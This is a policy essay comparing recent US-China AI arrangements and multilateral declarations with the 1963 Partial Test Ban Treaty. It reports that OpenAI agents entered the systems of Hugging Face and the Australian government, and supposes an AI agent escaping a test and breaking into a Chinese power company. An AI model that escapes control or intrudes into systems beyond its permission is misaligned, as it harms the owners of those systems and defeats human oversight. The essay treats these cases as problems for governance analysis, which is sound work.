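Neither government has publicly said which incidents would require an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. According to EconoTimes, the public statements also leave open who would staff the channel and what either government should do after an alert.

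Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan. Under that standard, it would probably not have had to alert China to the summer's best-known incidents, because OpenAI's agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face and the Australian government, neither of which is Chinese. A channel between Washington and Beijing might therefore not cover most of the accidents that led governments to want one.

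The channel could be more useful in an emergency between the two countries. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and enters the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, which could look like the start of an attack. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which EconoTimes summarises. He argued that Washington and Beijing have not settled which incidents to report or how each should react to a report.

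If an AI agent escaped, Washington could quickly call Beijing with the time of the escape, the affected systems and the steps to stop it. China would still have to decide whether to believe the account, because a government that had ordered an attack could make the same claim. Records of the agent's actions would help, but they might also reveal how the model works and what it can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

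The threshold for reporting an incident involves a similar compromise. If governments had to report every failed test, officials could miss the serious cases among hundreds of trivial ones, but an alert required only after people have died could come too late to prevent a crisis.

Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz. The original, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963, was a teleprinter line. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the two governments had taken hours to arrive. The agreement specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio link, and required each government to ensure that messages reached its leader promptly.

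A later agreement, made in 1971 between the United States and the Soviet Union, is closer to what an AI channel needs. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open permanent, staffed centres for exchanging notices. The AI channel has no publicly known trigger for sending a notice, duty to act or staff.

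Even a well-designed channel is useless if one side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. China has sometimes treated contact as a favour it can withdraw to show displeasure. An AI channel would work better if technical staff could exchange alerts automatically, without a minister having to decide whether to take a call.

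### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China. The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his remarks.

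Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without a human. Letting a drone pick its own target during a battle would break a rule about any military decision, but it could comply with a rule about launching major operations, because a person had started the battle.

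Any of these versions would cover more than the 2024 understanding, which applied only to nuclear weapons. But "involvement" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed, since an officer who only receives a report is in some sense involved. How far China agrees with Bessent's account is also uncertain. China's foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

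BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims more than either government reportedly said. Without a published list of guardrails, the phrase "minimum guardrails" gives little indication of what either country must do. The article also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, neither government had announced a separate date for it, and neither appears to have announced a session since. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. The Shenzhen meeting is therefore weak evidence that a regular dialogue now exists.

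Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The United States could instead have offered access to rented chips in return for safety commitments. Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

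### Coalitions without the rivals

A group of mostly smaller powers took the opposite approach on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met. Their declaration, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two signatories from Finland. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

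The following day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. Another country may have joined, or the count may include Finland twice.

The signatories made three requests:

- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation;
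- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

These requests are more ambitious than anything the United States and China have announced together. But the signatories only "call for" them and did not promise to pass a testing law by a certain date or to report their own incidents to one another, so a government could sign the declaration without changing anything.

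Neither the United States nor China signed. The other three permanent members of the Security Council were also missing from the original list, including France, which called the Council's meeting. India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea were missing too. The declaration remained open for other leaders to endorse.

The signatories have some influence over frontier AI even without the United States and China. The European Union can set conditions for companies that want to sell there. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore host large data centres. By using these advantages together, the signatories could persuade developers to accept independent tests, but they have not said that they will.

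France followed with its own declaration in Paris on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

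The Paris declaration partly makes up for the US government's absence by including American companies. OpenAI can publish test results in the declaration's format without waiting for the White House. Outsiders can see whether a company publishes anything, but they cannot easily tell whether it left out the worst results. A company can also stop publishing when doing so hurts its interests, especially if its competitors never signed. The signatories did not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

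### The Partial Test Ban Treaty as a test case

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement among a few states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in Moscow from 15 to 25 July. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and the three governments then opened it to every country. More than 120 states have since joined.

However, the same three governments had already failed in years of talks, so the size of the group does not explain the speed. They succeeded only after they left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

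China and France never joined the treaty. China called it a fraud that would preserve the existing powers' monopoly, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. France had already tested one in 1960. The two countries carried out more than 60 atmospheric nuclear tests after 1963. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980.

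The treaty still achieved a great deal without them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out more than 400 atmospheric tests before signing and none afterwards. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000.

The arms race continued through underground tests, which account for about three-quarters of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests in history. Most of them took place after the treaty. The three founders also kept control of the treaty's terms, since an amendment needs the consent of all three as well as a majority of members. When other members tried to extend the ban to underground tests in 1991, the United States and Britain opposed the amendment, and it failed.

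The treaty therefore dealt with the harm that other countries could see and measure, but not with the competition that caused it. An AI incident channel could have a similar result, preventing a misunderstanding after an escaped agent causes damage while both countries keep training more capable models as fast as they can. That would be worth having, as cleaner air was in 1963. But it would do less than the test ban, which stopped a dangerous activity, because governments would only use the channel to alert each other after something had gone wrong.

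Countries also have no easy way to detect violations of an AI agreement from abroad, as they can with atmospheric nuclear tests. They could come closest by choosing commitments that leave public evidence, such as publishing test results or notifying a government when an AI agent has entered its systems. A government that later discovers an intrusion can then check whether it received the warning.

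### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Members | Obligation | Means of checking | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | United States and China | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | One year after the leaders agreed to hold AI talks |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Set up a channel; no published duty to report any particular incident | None published | Four months after the May summit; details still open |
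| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Humans take part in major military actions, according to the United States | None published | Two months after the September summit |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | None; it makes requests | None; it proposes exploring an institution that could verify | Two months after the Hugging Face break-in |
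| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, plus civil society groups | Build a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive results | Outsiders can see what members publish; independent evaluation promised | Seven weeks after the Council session |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Three countries, later more than 120 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Each country's own monitoring from outside | Under two weeks in Moscow, after nearly five years of talks |

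The recent AI arrangements were all reached quickly, partly because they left difficult work for later. Only the test ban combined a clear prohibition with a practical way to detect violations. Of the AI agreements, the Paris declaration comes closest to a commitment that outsiders can check. The US and Chinese governments, which could do the most to reduce the risk, have not joined it and have promised less in writing than the others.

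### Objections to small-group agreements

Critics say that a few powerful states have no right to decide the future of a technology that affects everyone. The strength of this objection depends on what those states agree to. If the United States and China promise to warn each other about accidents, only they take on new duties, so they hardly need anyone else's permission. The objection is much stronger if they divide chips between themselves, set technical standards for other countries, or restrict who else may build advanced AI.

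The declaration that Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued in Shenzhen on 19 November shows why others might be suspicious. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the three promised dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable, and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) argues that nearly all of its commitments protect the signatories from accountability, repeat an old promise, or concern fuel. It adds that they would leave UN reform to the countries that already have a veto. A small group of states working on AI could likewise agree mainly that nobody should restrain its members.

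Poorer countries have a related complaint, which is that an escaped agent could damage a hospital in a country with no AI developers, no seat in the talks and few experts to work out what happened. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, condemned exclusive "small circles" on 23 September, and two days later his government had agreed on a channel with only the United States. The channel does not prevent any country from using AI, as Fu could point out, but it gives Australian or Kenyan officials no right to an alert.

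The founders could answer much of this objection without slowing down by letting other governments join on the same terms and promising to warn any country whose systems an agent enters, whether or not it has joined. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents already handles warnings to affected countries in roughly this way. The test ban's founders opened their treaty to others within days, although they kept the right to block amendments. Poorer countries would also need technical help to act on these warnings.

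Small-group agreements can also depend too much on particular leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor might have a very different relationship with Xi or with whoever then leads China. The 2024 Geneva dialogue did not continue after the last change of American president, and the two governments lost two years before they returned to the subject.

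A treaty would be harder to abandon. The test ban outlasted President John F. Kennedy, who was assassinated in November 1963, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who lost power less than a year later. But a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved. Permanent staff and regular test messages may protect an incident channel better than a formal signature, because officials who use a line every week have a practical reason to keep it open and are more likely to notice if it lapses.

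The last objection is that a small agreement can reduce the pressure for a wider one. After the 1963 partial test ban, the public worried less about nuclear tests because the fallout had largely stopped, and governments took another 33 years to adopt a treaty banning all tests. Supporters can answer that the 1963 ban helped build enough trust for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. Both effects are plausible, and no one can know what would have happened if the three powers had held out for a complete ban.

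On AI, the United States openly prefers bilateral talks to wider rules. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which is a bad sign for Britain's plan for common standards in the G20. But Washington opposed global rules before it had a channel with China, so giving up the channel probably wouldn't change its position.
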